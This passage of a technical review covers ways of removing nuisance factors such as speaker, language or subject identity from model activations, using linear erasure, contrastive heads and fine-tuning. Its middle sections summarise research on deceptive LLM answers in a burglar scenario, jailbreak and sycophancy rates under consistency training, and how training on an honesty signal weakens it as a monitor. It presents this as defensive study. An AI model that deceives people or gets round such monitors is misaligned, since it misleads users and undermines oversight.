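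The ablation in the table replaces the frozen model but keeps both losses, so it can't separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of the adversary. The adversary's accuracy stayed near chance throughout training, including the first 200 steps, when it had no influence on the head. That influence therefore can't explain the near-chance accuracy, and a classifier trained afterwards might still identify the language. Menta did not include the obvious untrained baseline of subtracting each language's mean from the frozen WavLM vectors.

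### Language identity in search

Multilingual search offers a direct comparison between training and LEACE. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned three multilingual encoders on English search data and penalised correlation between the embeddings and the language of the text:

**L = L_rank + (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ |corr(xᵢ, zⱼ)|**

- L_rank is a contrastive loss that pulls queries towards relevant documents.
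- xᵢ is one of the embedding's k entries.
- zⱼ is 1 for texts in language j and 0 for texts in the other n − 1 languages.

The contrastive pairs are all in English, so only the penalty discourages the encoder from representing which language a text is in. Computing the penalty requires texts labeled by language, but not translations of them.

Huang and colleagues also applied LEACE to the original encoders. They tested both methods on CLEF, where English queries search French, German and Italian documents, and on LAReQA, where questions and answers appear in 11 languages. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents rank near the top.

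| Encoder | Collection | Original | LEACE | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | CLEF | 34.6 | 34.6 | 39.1 |
| mDPR | LAReQA | 31.7 | 38.7 | 43.3 |
| mContriever | CLEF | 46.1 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| mContriever | LAReQA | 37.3 | 44.2 | 47.6 |
| LaBSE | CLEF | 44.2 | 44.6 | 47.0 |
| LaBSE | LAReQA | 64.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

On LAReQA, LEACE achieved about 60% of the trained method's gain for mDPR and 67% for mContriever, but it made LaBSE worse. LaBSE had already been trained on millions of translated sentences, and a linear classifier identified the language from its embeddings 82% of the time, compared with about 98% for the other two models.

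The trained method did better in every row, but probably not because it removed more information about the language. LEACE eliminates all linear correlation with the language on the data it was fitted to, while the penalty only reduces that correlation. Fine-tuning can also improve how an encoder matches content across languages, which a fixed projection like LEACE can't do.

As fine-tuning continued, newly trained linear classifiers identified the language less accurately, but Huang and colleagues report that a neural network could still recover it. They also tested languages absent from the penalty's training data, such as Yoruba, where mDPR's score rose from 39.6 to 58.5 and the other two encoders also improved. Huang and colleagues did not report LEACE's results on that test. Their comparison with LEACE includes some languages absent from the training data (Italian in CLEF and Greek,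 Turkish and Vietnamese in LAReQA), but its scores combine these with other languages, so they don't show how either method does on new languages alone.

In other studies, the benefit of linear erasure depended on the task. Fan and colleagues found that LEACE raised the share of German–Italian searches that ranked the right document first by up to 65 percentage points, but *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) found almost no benefit when matching images with text. There, LEACE reduced language identification from at least 99% to chance, but search results changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing the same number of random directions, a control for the effect of removing any directions at all, changed the results about as much. A nuisance factor can therefore be easy to read without causing the errors that a researcher wants to fix.

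In *LangSAE Editing*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on frozen embeddings instead of fine-tuning the encoder. They find the features that respond to particular languages, switch them off and rebuild the embedding. This method is closer to a head than Huang and colleagues' is, but they choose the features using activation statistics rather than contrastive pairs.

### Dialect, age and gender

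Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, compared a contrastive method directly with a linear one. (This is not the team behind the encoding probe.) They trained a two-layer encoder on fixed embeddings with the loss

**L = α·L_class + β·(L_target − L_group)**

L_class is an ordinary classification loss for the target. L_target is a supervised contrastive loss that pulls together items with the same target label. L_group is the same loss with the nuisance as the label, but it is subtracted, so items from the same group move apart and the groups mix. The fear example would need subject labels only to choose cross-subject pairs, whereas this loss also uses the nuisance label to push items apart.

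The linear baseline was INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the nuisance and projects its weight directions out of the activations. Each table cell shows target accuracy, then a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the nuisance.

| Target and nuisance | No removal | INLP | Adversary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and dialect in tweets | 72.1% / 85.8% | 72.8% / 68.2% | 74.5% / 82.0% | 75.8% / 55.8% |
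| Hate speech and author's age | 85.0% / 62.7% | 83.8% / 56.8% | 84.0% / 58.4% | 83.6% / 52.8% |
| Profession and gender in biographies | 82.2% / 99.2% | 79.4% / 92.8% | 79.7% / 71.4% | 81.7% / 75.2% |
| Activity and gender in photographs | 59.0% / 72.8% | 57.4% / 60.1% | 58.4% / 67.3% | 57.1% / 64.4% |

The contrastive method did best on the tweets, where its target accuracy was highest and its leakage lowest. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones used one dialect. The test data were balanced, so methods that counteract the training imbalance can improve accuracy. The researchers could have balanced the training data, since they had labels for both factors. They cited earlier work to dismiss balancing as ineffective and did not include it as a baseline.

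The other results are less favourable. On the photographs, INLP left less information about gender than the contrastive method and gave slightly higher accuracy. On the biographies, the contrastive method barely changed the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession. When Shen and colleagues dropped the classification loss, trained the encoder contrastively and then fitted a classifier to its output, profession accuracy fell to 56.6%. They suggest that contrastive training separates target classes poorly when there are many of them, as with the 28 professions here. In a test with only nurses and surgeons, the full method reduced the gap between men and women from 16.7 points to 4.9, while accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%.

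Their ablation is more informative than those for ContentVec and LASE because it changes the loss while keeping the data fixed. On the tweets, the full loss did better on every measure than versions with only one of the two contrastive parts.

INLP is a weak representative of linear erasure, though, since it can remove many more dimensions than necessary and still leave the nuisance readable. LEACE did not exist in 2021, so the study could not include it. Leakage to a nonlinear classifier may also be higher than the table shows, and each nuisance had only two values, so removal could not be tested on new identities. Tests of recent nonlinear erasers on large language models fill some of these gaps, but none of these erasers is contrastive.

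### Backgrounds in photographs

Refitting a classifier can be enough even when its training data strongly link the target with a nuisance. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied images of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. They measured accuracy in the group where a network did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

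| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy with a plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could classify the birds when the background was removed. Its features contained the target, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the features and refitted only the last layer, using logistic regression on held-out images with equal numbers from every group. This matched or outperformed more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. Refitting on the original training images worked less well.

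The method fails if the features no longer contain enough information about the target. In one test, images combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, and the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly during training. The network's final features were then not enough to classify the vehicle accurately. They were enough when the correlation was 99%, or when easier images such as coats and dresses replaced the vehicles.

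In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that a network can discard useful attributes before its last layer. They trained a new classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A researcher who can't read fear from one layer should try other layers before training a head.

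For a language model, this remedy amounts to fitting a probe on balanced data, much as *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends for truth probes. But refitting leaves the nuisance in the features, so a similarity search on the bird images could still group them by background. The bird study doesn't try to remove the background, so it doesn't measure leakage. It also doesn't test whether the new classifier works on unfamiliar kinds of background.

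### The missing experiment

These studies can't show how much a contrastive loss would add for subject identity, because most of them changed several things at once.

| Study | What changed along with the contrastive loss | Untrained removal in the same study | Identities absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Altered voices, new labels and a speaker description | None | No separate leakage result |
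| Menta | Cross-language pairs and an adversary | None | Eight new voices |
| Huang and colleagues | The encoder's weights and a correlation penalty | LEACE | Several languages, but not scored separately in the comparison with LEACE |
| Shen and colleagues | A new encoder with a classification loss | INLP | None |

A better experiment would give every method the same data. One could extend the fear grid to 200 subjects, each with many afraid and calm sentences, and reserve 50 subjects for testing. All methods would use activations from the same layer of a frozen model, with settings chosen on the training subjects. As far as possible, each comparison below changes only one part of the procedure.

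| Method | Compare with | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, then a logistic-regression probe | The same probe on the original activations | The effect of removing the subject linearly |
| Linear head computed from cross-subject pairs | LEACE | The effect of using target pairs instead of subject labels |
| Linear head trained with InfoNCE on those pairs | The computed linear head | The effect of the loss and gradient training |
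| Nonlinear head trained as a classifier | The probe on the original activations | The effect of a nonlinear map |
| Nonlinear head trained contrastively | The same head trained as a classifier | The effect of the contrastive loss |
| Contrastive head with positives from any subject | The same head with positives only from other subjects | The effect of the pairs |

The experiment should test similarity search as well as classification, because a contrastive head may improve search even when it doesn't improve accuracy. For each new subject, the researcher would record how accurately a probe detects fear, how well its scores rank afraid sentences above calm ones, and how often the nearest sentence about another subject has the same state. A harder search would also include sentences about the same subject in the opposite state. To measure leakage, the researcher would train new linear and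 nonlinear probes to tell the new subjects apart. As a control, the researcher would remove as many random directions as LEACE removes, as in the image-search study.

Two variations would test the main reasons to expect linear methods to fail. The first would make some subjects afraid more often than others in the training data but keep the test data balanced. The second would add first-person sentences and sentences about two people in different states, where the direction of fear is more likely to depend on who feels it. Repeating the experiment with 20, 50 and 150 training subjects would show whether a nonlinear head needs more subjects than LEACE to generalize to new ones.

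This experiment would need little compute, because its head could be as small as LASE's, which took about 17 minutes to train on one GPU. Most of the work would be writing varied sentences and checking that "afraid" and "calm" are not the only words that distinguish the two states.

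## Training the language model instead of a head on top of it

A head cannot add information about fear to frozen activations, but fine-tuning the model can. If the activation at the full stop of "The nurse was afraid as the door opened" contains no information about fear, training can adjust the earlier layers to carry that information there from the word "afraid". Training could also reverse the thief's fear direction to match the nurse's, so that one line could separate four points that no line could separate before. Fine-tuning is still limited by the information in the text.

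Fine-tuning changes the model being measured. If a linear probe then detects fear for new subjects, that is not evidence that the original model encoded fear in the same way, since the training may have created the direction. A probe fitted before the training may also stop working. The change to the model matters little to a company that will deploy and monitor the fine-tuned version, but a researcher who wanted to learn how the original model represents fear now has a different model to study. Later layers also receive the altered activations, so the model may behave differently on tasks unrelated to fear.

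### Self-other overlap

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to process prompts about the model itself and prompts about someone else more similarly. They hoped to reduce deception, and drew on neuroscience research that links empathy to overlap in how the brain represents self and others.

Their training prompts come in pairs. In one, the model intends to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob intends to steal the item and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared error between the two activations:

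**L = MSE(A_self, A_other)**

Both activations are outputs of the attention block at one chosen layer. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, a common technique called LoRA. Fine-tuning all three models, with five random seeds each, took about 65 minutes on one GPU.

In the main test, the model is in a house with Bob, and both want to steal the more expensive of two objects. Bob asks where it is. If the model points him to the room with the cheaper object, the answer counts as deceptive. The researchers tested each fine-tuned model on 250 versions of this scenario, with objects and rooms that did not appear in training.

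| Measurement | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, original model | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Deceptive answers, original model told to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Deceptive answers after fine-tuning | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| MT-Bench score, before and after | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

MT-Bench is a general test of chat ability, so the smallest model lost no capability and the other two lost a modest amount. The starting rate seems to depend on the set-up, because the workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral.

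The effect carried over well to versions with a different name, goal or wording, but less well to new stories. In a treasure-hunt story, the two larger models stopped deceiving entirely, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of cases. In an escape-room story, Mistral's deception rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%.

What the models learned is less clear. In the training prompts about the model itself, the useful answer is also the true one, since a thief has no reason to go to the wrong room. A model that treats Bob's question as if it were its own will therefore name the right room, even if it has not become more honest in other situations. Critics have also objected that the same tendency would be harmful elsewhere. For example, a household robot asked to make someone a sandwich might make one for itself instead.

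The usual defence is that researchers can choose which pairs to train on and leave out questions such as whether the model or the user has a biological body. Some evidence supports this. Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the models could still report where Bob believed an object was after he and the model had seen it in different places. Accuracy stayed at 100% for Mistral and Gemma and fell from 100% to 95.2% for CalmeRys. But this is one simple scenario, and the researchers did not test models trained to hide their intentions, which they left to future work.

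The link between overlap and honesty is also weaker for Gemma than for the other models. The difference between self and other, averaged over its feed-forward layers, stayed at 0.527 even though deception fell by 90 points. The researchers then measured the attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. Because they chose this measurement after the first one showed no change, the result is less convincing than a prediction made in advance.

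### Pulling pairs together without pushing others apart

This loss has no negatives, so unlike a contrastive loss, it doesn't protect against collapse. A model that produced the same vector for every prompt would have a loss of zero. With InfoNCE and one negative, that model would have a loss of log 2, the same as random guessing, and training would push the vectors apart.

A milder failure, which is easy to miss, is that all the activations shrink. Multiplying every activation by 0.85 reduces the mean squared error by about 28% without making self and other any more alike relative to other differences. Mistral's average error over its feed-forward layers fell by 27%, from 0.107 to 0.078. Shrinkage alone could explain that drop, and the error can't show whether it does. Comparing the distance within pairs with the distance between unrelated prompts would help distinguish shrinkage from a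 relative increase in similarity.

In practice, several things may have prevented collapse. The researchers changed few weights, applied the loss at one layer and used a narrow set of prompts. In a separate experiment with small agents that move around a two-dimensional world, they added a second term:

**L = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline)**

v_current is the velocity the agent in training chooses, and v_baseline is the velocity the original agent chooses in the same position. The second term penalises changes in behaviour, which preserves useful distinctions between self and other. The language-model experiments did not include this kind of term.

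The same experiment shows how training on a measurement can make it less useful as evidence. Before any overlap training, the average overlap distinguished agents trained to deceive from honest ones with 94% accuracy over a few hundred episodes, and 100% over more episodes. Once a researcher trains an agent to increase that overlap, a high value is no longer independent evidence that the agent is honest.

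### A fixed target for the activations

Activation consistency training avoids collapse in a different way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, wanted models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer or a role-play that wraps a harmful request. They paired each wrapped prompt with its clean version and minimised

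**L = average over t and l of ‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_θ₀(clean)‖²**

- t is the token position and l is the layer.
- h_θ is the activation of the model in training.
- h_θ₀ is the activation of the model as it was before training.

The second activation comes from the original model, so it stays fixed during training. If two clean prompts have activations a distance d apart, a model that maps both wrapped versions to the midpoint still has a squared error of d²/4 on each. The loss therefore penalizes merging prompts that the original model distinguishes, as negatives would in a contrastive loss.

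Training at every token position made the models unstable, so the researchers applied the loss only to the final tokens that both prompts share. Before any training, they tested the idea by copying clean activations into a small model as it read a wrapped prompt. Copying them at every layer raised the share of answers that resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to 86%, while doing so at one layer raised it only to 65%.

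The main comparison was with training on outputs, which teaches the model to answer the wrapped prompt as it originally answered the clean one. In the table, "resisted" is the share of questions on which the model did not adopt the user's wrong answer, and "jailbroken" is the share of harmful requests in the ClearHarm test set that it fulfilled.

| Model | Resisted: original | Resisted: activations | Resisted: outputs | Jailbroken: original | Jailbroken: activations | Jailbroken: outputs |
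|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

Training on activations and training on outputs handled users' suggestions about equally well. Training on outputs worked much better against jailbreaks, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On one test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.1% of harmless requests before training, 95.2% after training on activations and 73.1% after training on outputs. Doing both at once gave almost the same result as training on outputs alone. Irpan and colleagues had expected training on activations to be either impossible or clearly better,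 and report that they were wrong.

Their most useful finding for someone who reads activations is that the two methods changed the model differently. Training Gemma 3 4B on outputs made its answers to clean and wrapped prompts more alike but moved the activations for those prompts further apart. Training on activations brought the activations closer together but barely reduced the loss on outputs. Similar answers to two prompts are therefore poor evidence that the model's activations are similar.

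Applying the method to subject identity would require a substitute for the clean prompt, because a sentence about fear has to be about someone. One could average the original model's activations over all sentences about fear and use that average as the target for each of them, and likewise for calm. This would keep the two states as far apart as they were, but would also push the model towards class collapse, since every sentence about fear would have the same target.

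The method also uses the model's behaviour on clean prompts as the target. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where that behaviour was acceptable. This precaution seems necessary, because *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

### Removing a direction while the model trains

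Another approach, concept ablation fine-tuning, projects a direction out of the activations during training but not afterwards. It adds no loss on the activations. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used it to control which generalization models learn when the training data support more than one.

During training, later layers receive nothing along the removed direction. The gradient that flows back to earlier layers also has no component along that direction, so it does not push those layers to change their output along it. The model has to fit the training data with other features.

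To find the directions, the researchers fine-tuned a model normally, compared its activations with the original's, and interpreted the main axes of the difference by reading texts at their extremes. They also tried features from sparse autoencoders. They then repeated the fine-tuning without the directions that looked undesirable. On insecure code, the method reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions by a factor of 18 for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 6 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The models still learned to write insecure code. Removing random directions worked less well, as did training on fewer examples, so the benefit did not come just from learning less. (Nadaf's removal of speaker directions during fine-tuning, described earlier, follows the same plan.)

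The researchers also built multiple-choice tasks in which an irrelevant cue predicted the right answer in every training example, then reversed the cue in the test. On some of these tasks, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100%. This setup resembles the fear grid's hardest case, where subject and state always coincide and reweighting cannot help. A researcher who already has a direction for the subject can still stop the model from relying on it.

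The method failed on a task that mixed questions about subject–verb agreement with questions about pronouns. kh4dien and colleagues had difficulty isolating features for these related concepts, so they had no clean direction to remove. Fear may be easier to separate from subject identity than these two points of grammar are from each other, but separating fear from sadness, or a nurse from a doctor, may be no easier. The researchers also warn that a model may learn to bypass the projection, or learn another unwanted rule that nobody anticipated.

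Even when this training succeeds, it only stops the model from relying on who the text is about. The component removed during training is present in the activations again afterward, and a probe or a similarity search may still pick it up. The method therefore doesn't fix activations that reveal who the text is about.

### Contrastive unlearning

Training the model's own weights with a contrastive loss does not necessarily hide anything. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds such a loss to existing methods for making a model forget chosen material. For each text to forget, the positive is a paraphrase, and the negatives are texts whose content the model should keep. The full training loss combines this contrastive term with one that unlearns the chosen material and one that preserves the rest.

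The contrastive term gathers the material to forget in one region and moves it away from everything else. If it works, a probe could identify that material more easily. This makes sense for unlearning, because the forgetting term can then change that region with less damage to others. Suppressing a nuisance factor requires the opposite. If the texts to forget were all about the nurse, their paraphrases would be about her too, and the loss would fall as the model represented her more distinctly.

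### Training may work best where a probe already works

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that fine-tuning can, as hoped, create a shared fear direction where the model had none.

One study took relations that models already encoded, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label. If "crab" replaces Europe, the correct answer for both Paris and Munich is "crab". The study fine-tuned each model on the labels for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can get Munich right only by using what it already encodes about the two cities.

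Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could read the original relation from the activations for subjects it had not seen. Across 70 relations, the probe's performance predicted how well the new labels generalised, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how accurately the model recalled the relation, the numbers of answers and subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large body of training text. Recall accuracy alone was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74.

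The fine-tuned models' mistakes also matched the probe's top answers more often than expected by chance. When the researchers translated each wrong label back to the original answer, 21.5% were among the probe's three highest-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers. For the original model's own three highest-ranked answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

If the pattern holds for fear, contrastive fine-tuning will generalise best to new subjects when a probe can already read fear for them, which is when the training is least needed. The result for training subjects carries over fairly directly. Every model reached perfect accuracy on its training subjects, even for relations that generalised badly, so a fine-tuned model that represents fear alike for every training subject may also have learned little that applies to new ones.

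Other parts of Mehri and Schütze's work apply less well here. They trained models to produce new labels, with a loss on the output, rather than to remove a nuisance or pull activations together. Training on pairs that deliberately vary the subject might create a shared direction that their training did not encourage. Their subjects were also entities with fixed properties, while fear is a temporary state that the sentence itself describes. Their result is a correlation across relations, so it does not show that making a relation more linear would make it generalise.

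The probe also used only the 16 directions along which the activations varied most. A target with a small share of the variance could lie outside those directions and score badly, even if a probe on the whole activation could read it. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how much of the variance each factor accounts for. That would be discouraging for contrastive training, which is usually tried when the target is weak and the nuisance is dominant, but nobody seems to have tested this interpretation.

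### Fast suppression and slow drift

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from acting on a factor long before the factor disappears from its activations. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. They trained small models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the expansions, such as three out of six.

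The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from about half to nearly zero. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the input, the models still represented it almost exactly like a permitted expansion of the same symbol, and could still use it to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The loss of behaviour and the loss of the representation depend differently on the learning rate η. After t steps, a weight has moved by about ηt if successive updates push it in the same direction, and by about η√t if they fluctuate at random. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. The loss of behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of the representation the second. With a learning rate ten times lower, the behaviour would take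 ten times as many steps to disappear and the representation a hundred times as many.

This suggests that the representation faded through accumulated noise, not because training worked against it. Consistent with this, a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented the fading, while sufficiently strong weight decay made it happen sooner. Training for longer is therefore a poor way to remove a nuisance, because noise may also erode other distinctions that the fine-tuning data do not require.

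The researchers found a similar separation in an eight-layer model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered French immediately when they reintroduced it before that deterioration, but relearned it much less readily when they reintroduced it afterwards. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they saw the separation only in some cases.

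These experiments trained on outputs and had no loss on the activations, so they are most relevant to methods that do the same. A model fine-tuned to answer the same way about the nurse and the thief may still encode the difference, and a similarity search over its activations may still group sentences by subject. Self-other overlap and activation consistency training act directly on the activations, so they don't rely on slow drift to change them. But they act only at chosen layers or token positions, and the subject may remain readable at others. A leakage test on the fine-tuned model should therefore cover several layers and positions.

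## The argument for training, premise by premise

A researcher who wants to train a contrastive head on frozen activations needs six things to be true:

1. The subject is a nuisance factor for the intended use.
2. It measurably harms that use.
3. Balanced refitting and linear erasure fail on held-out subjects.
4. The target is present in the activations.
5. There are enough pairs that change the subject and keep the target, with subjects left over for testing.
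6. Later claims will be about the trained detector, not the original model.

The researcher should try contrastive training only if all six premises are true. Even then, the premises justify only a trial, because an ordinary classifier trained on the same data may do just as well.

### The subject is a nuisance

The swap test settles this on paper. If changing only the subject changes the correct answer, the premise is false.

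Many texts imply fear without naming it, and the subject is then part of the evidence. "The child hid behind the door" probably describes a game, while "The thief hid behind the door" may describe someone who is afraid of the police. A head can still keep the inference and drop the subject, because the model has processed the whole sentence by the time it computes the activation at the full stop. But the training pairs must match sentences by the person's state. If they match by wording, the head will learn to treat these two sentences alike.

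### The subject harms the use

To test this premise, the researcher writes down the performance the application needs, then runs the intended classifier or search on held-out subjects. If it performs well enough, the premise is false, even if a probe can identify the subject every time. Comparing this result with performance on new sentences about familiar subjects shows how much performance depends on having seen the subject in training.

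A probe can score much higher when the same people appear in its training and test data. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a small neural network predicted from a Llama model's activations whether the model had correctly answered a question about a person. Its AUC was 0.90 when questions about the same person could appear in both sets, but 0.77 when they could not (another passage of the paper gives 0.73). The drop was 0.19 for a Mistral model and 0.15 for a Qwen model. One evaluation used cross-validation and the other a single test set, which may explain part of the gap.

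Texts about new people may also differ in topic or length, so such a drop doesn't prove that the subject caused it. The researcher can check by swapping only the subject in each sentence. If the scores barely change, a head that ignores the subject won't solve the problem.

### Balancing and erasure fail

The premise can be tested by scoring two methods on held-out subjects. The first refits the probe with equal numbers of sentences in every cell of the grid, and the second linearly erases the subject from the activations. If either method meets the requirement, the premise is false.

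Balancing the training data can have a large effect on its own. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), Devbunova trained a linear probe to detect whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from ordinary use, with the prompt's format as the nuisance factor. After training on benchmark questions and casual requests, the probe misclassified 94.5% of the ordinary requests that had a benchmark format. After training on all four combinations of format and context, it misclassified 7.2%, even though the activations were the same both times. The study tested one model, and the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the second probe may have partly learned to recognise the sources.

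Someone who hopes to train a head has little incentive to make simpler methods work, so if those methods fail, the cause may only be poor tuning. They should get the same choice of layers and settings as the head, and the tuning must not use the test data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which had only 100 examples with 8,192 entries each, chose the penalty on the probe's weights in a separate inner round of cross-validation. It then shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer to estimate the score expected by chance.

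### The target is present

The researcher tests this premise by fitting the most capable probes available, including a small neural network and a separate probe for each subject. If all of them perform at chance on new sentences, the premise is false for practical purposes.

Failure to find the target is weak evidence that it is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the target is not linearly readable at the chosen layer and position. Before giving up, the researcher should try other layers, other positions and nonlinear probes, and check for software errors. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe on a Mistral model had an AUC of 0.534 when the code inserted the start-of-text token twice. The result changed after the researchers fixed the error.

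A high score can mislead too, because the probe may be detecting words such as "afraid". In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier that only counted words recovered the label from the prompts with an AUC of 0.993. If counting words detects fear as well as the probe does, the probe's score is weak evidence of how the model represents fear, and the application may not need activations. A better test would use sentences that show fear without naming it.

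### There are enough pairs and subjects

The test is a calculation of how precisely the available subjects can measure the effect of training. Sentences about the same subject tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than independent ones. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a standard formula for how much this raises the variance of an estimate:

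**1 + (M − 1)ρ**

Here M is the number of sentences per subject and ρ is the correlation between the results for two sentences about the same subject. With 50 test subjects, 40 sentences each and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 4.9, so the 2,000 sentences are equivalent to about 408 independent ones. Doubling the number of sentences per subject raises that to about 449, while doubling the number of subjects instead raises it to about 816. The premise is false if the resulting interval is wider than the smallest improvement that would matter.

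Generating thousands of pairs with a language model takes little effort but may not satisfy this premise, because the sentences often follow a few templates and can produce almost identical activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control that should have been uninformative, but its probe had an AUC close to 1 because near-duplicates were in both the training and test data. Keeping each group of near-duplicates entirely in one or the other solved the problem. More pairs are useful if they add varied subjects and situations.

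### Later claims will be about the detector

The researcher tests this premise by writing down the intended conclusion before training. "This head detects fear in text about new people" passes the test, but "The model represents fear in the same way for everyone" fails because the training was designed to make the head's output the same for everyone.

A head trained on frozen activations can only use information already in them, so its success shows that the activations contained enough information to work out the answer. But an ordinary probe would support the same conclusion with fewer assumptions, and neither method would show that the model uses that information.

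If the researcher fine-tunes the model instead, this limited conclusion applies only to the fine-tuned model. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) measured how much activations changed in 190 standard fine-tuning runs, some with contrastive losses. In 189 of them, activations changed more in layers closer to the output. Activations read from an earlier layer would therefore usually be closer to the original model's, but would still differ from them.

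### The order of the tests

The tests that take the least effort come first, so they don't follow the order of the premises. The effort estimates below are rough and assume the project has already stored its activations.

| Step | Cost | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the swap test and write down the intended claim | Under an hour | A swap changes the answer, or the claim is about the original model. |
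| Count the subjects and calculate the precision | Under an hour | There are too few subjects. Collect more before continuing. |
| Run a linear probe or a search on held-out subjects | Minutes of computing | Performance meets the requirement. |
| Refit on balanced data, then erase the subject | Minutes of computing, plus writing any missing sentences | Either method meets the requirement. |
| Fit nonlinear and per-subject probes | Hours, including tuning | Every probe is at chance, or only the per-subject probes work. |
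| Run the trial | Days, mostly spent writing and checking sentences | The head misses the success criterion. |

### Five invented result patterns

The numbers in this table are invented AUCs, and the application is a classifier that needs an AUC of at least 0.90. The per-subject probes are scored on new sentences about their own subjects, and the other probes on held-out subjects.

| Pattern | Linear probe | After erasure | Nonlinear probe | Per-subject probes | Decision |
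|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | – | – | – | Do not train. |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | – | – | Erase the subject. |
| C | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.93 | – | Use a nonlinear head, and test whether a contrastive loss improves it. |
| D | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.94 | Collect more subjects, or train one probe per subject. |
| E | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | Do not train a head. |

In pattern A, the subject may still dominate the activations, but it doesn't harm the classifier. A similarity search on the same activations could fail, so a researcher who needs one has to test it separately.

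Pattern B suggests that the subjects' offsets were distorting the scores and that new subjects' offsets lie mostly along directions the eraser removed. A nonlinear head might also reach 0.95, but it would take more work and could overfit.

Pattern C is the best case for a trained nonlinear map, but the nonlinear probe is already such a map, trained with a classification loss, and it already meets the requirement. A contrastive loss therefore has to improve on 0.93 rather than 0.72. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicted whether a model would answer correctly, a neural network also beat a linear probe for one model at a high reasoning setting, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.64. Under standard decoding the network gave little or no improvement, and when the target was the model's rate of success, high reasoning reduced the network's performance more than the linear probe's.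 The gain from a nonlinear probe on one target therefore does not reliably predict the gain on another.

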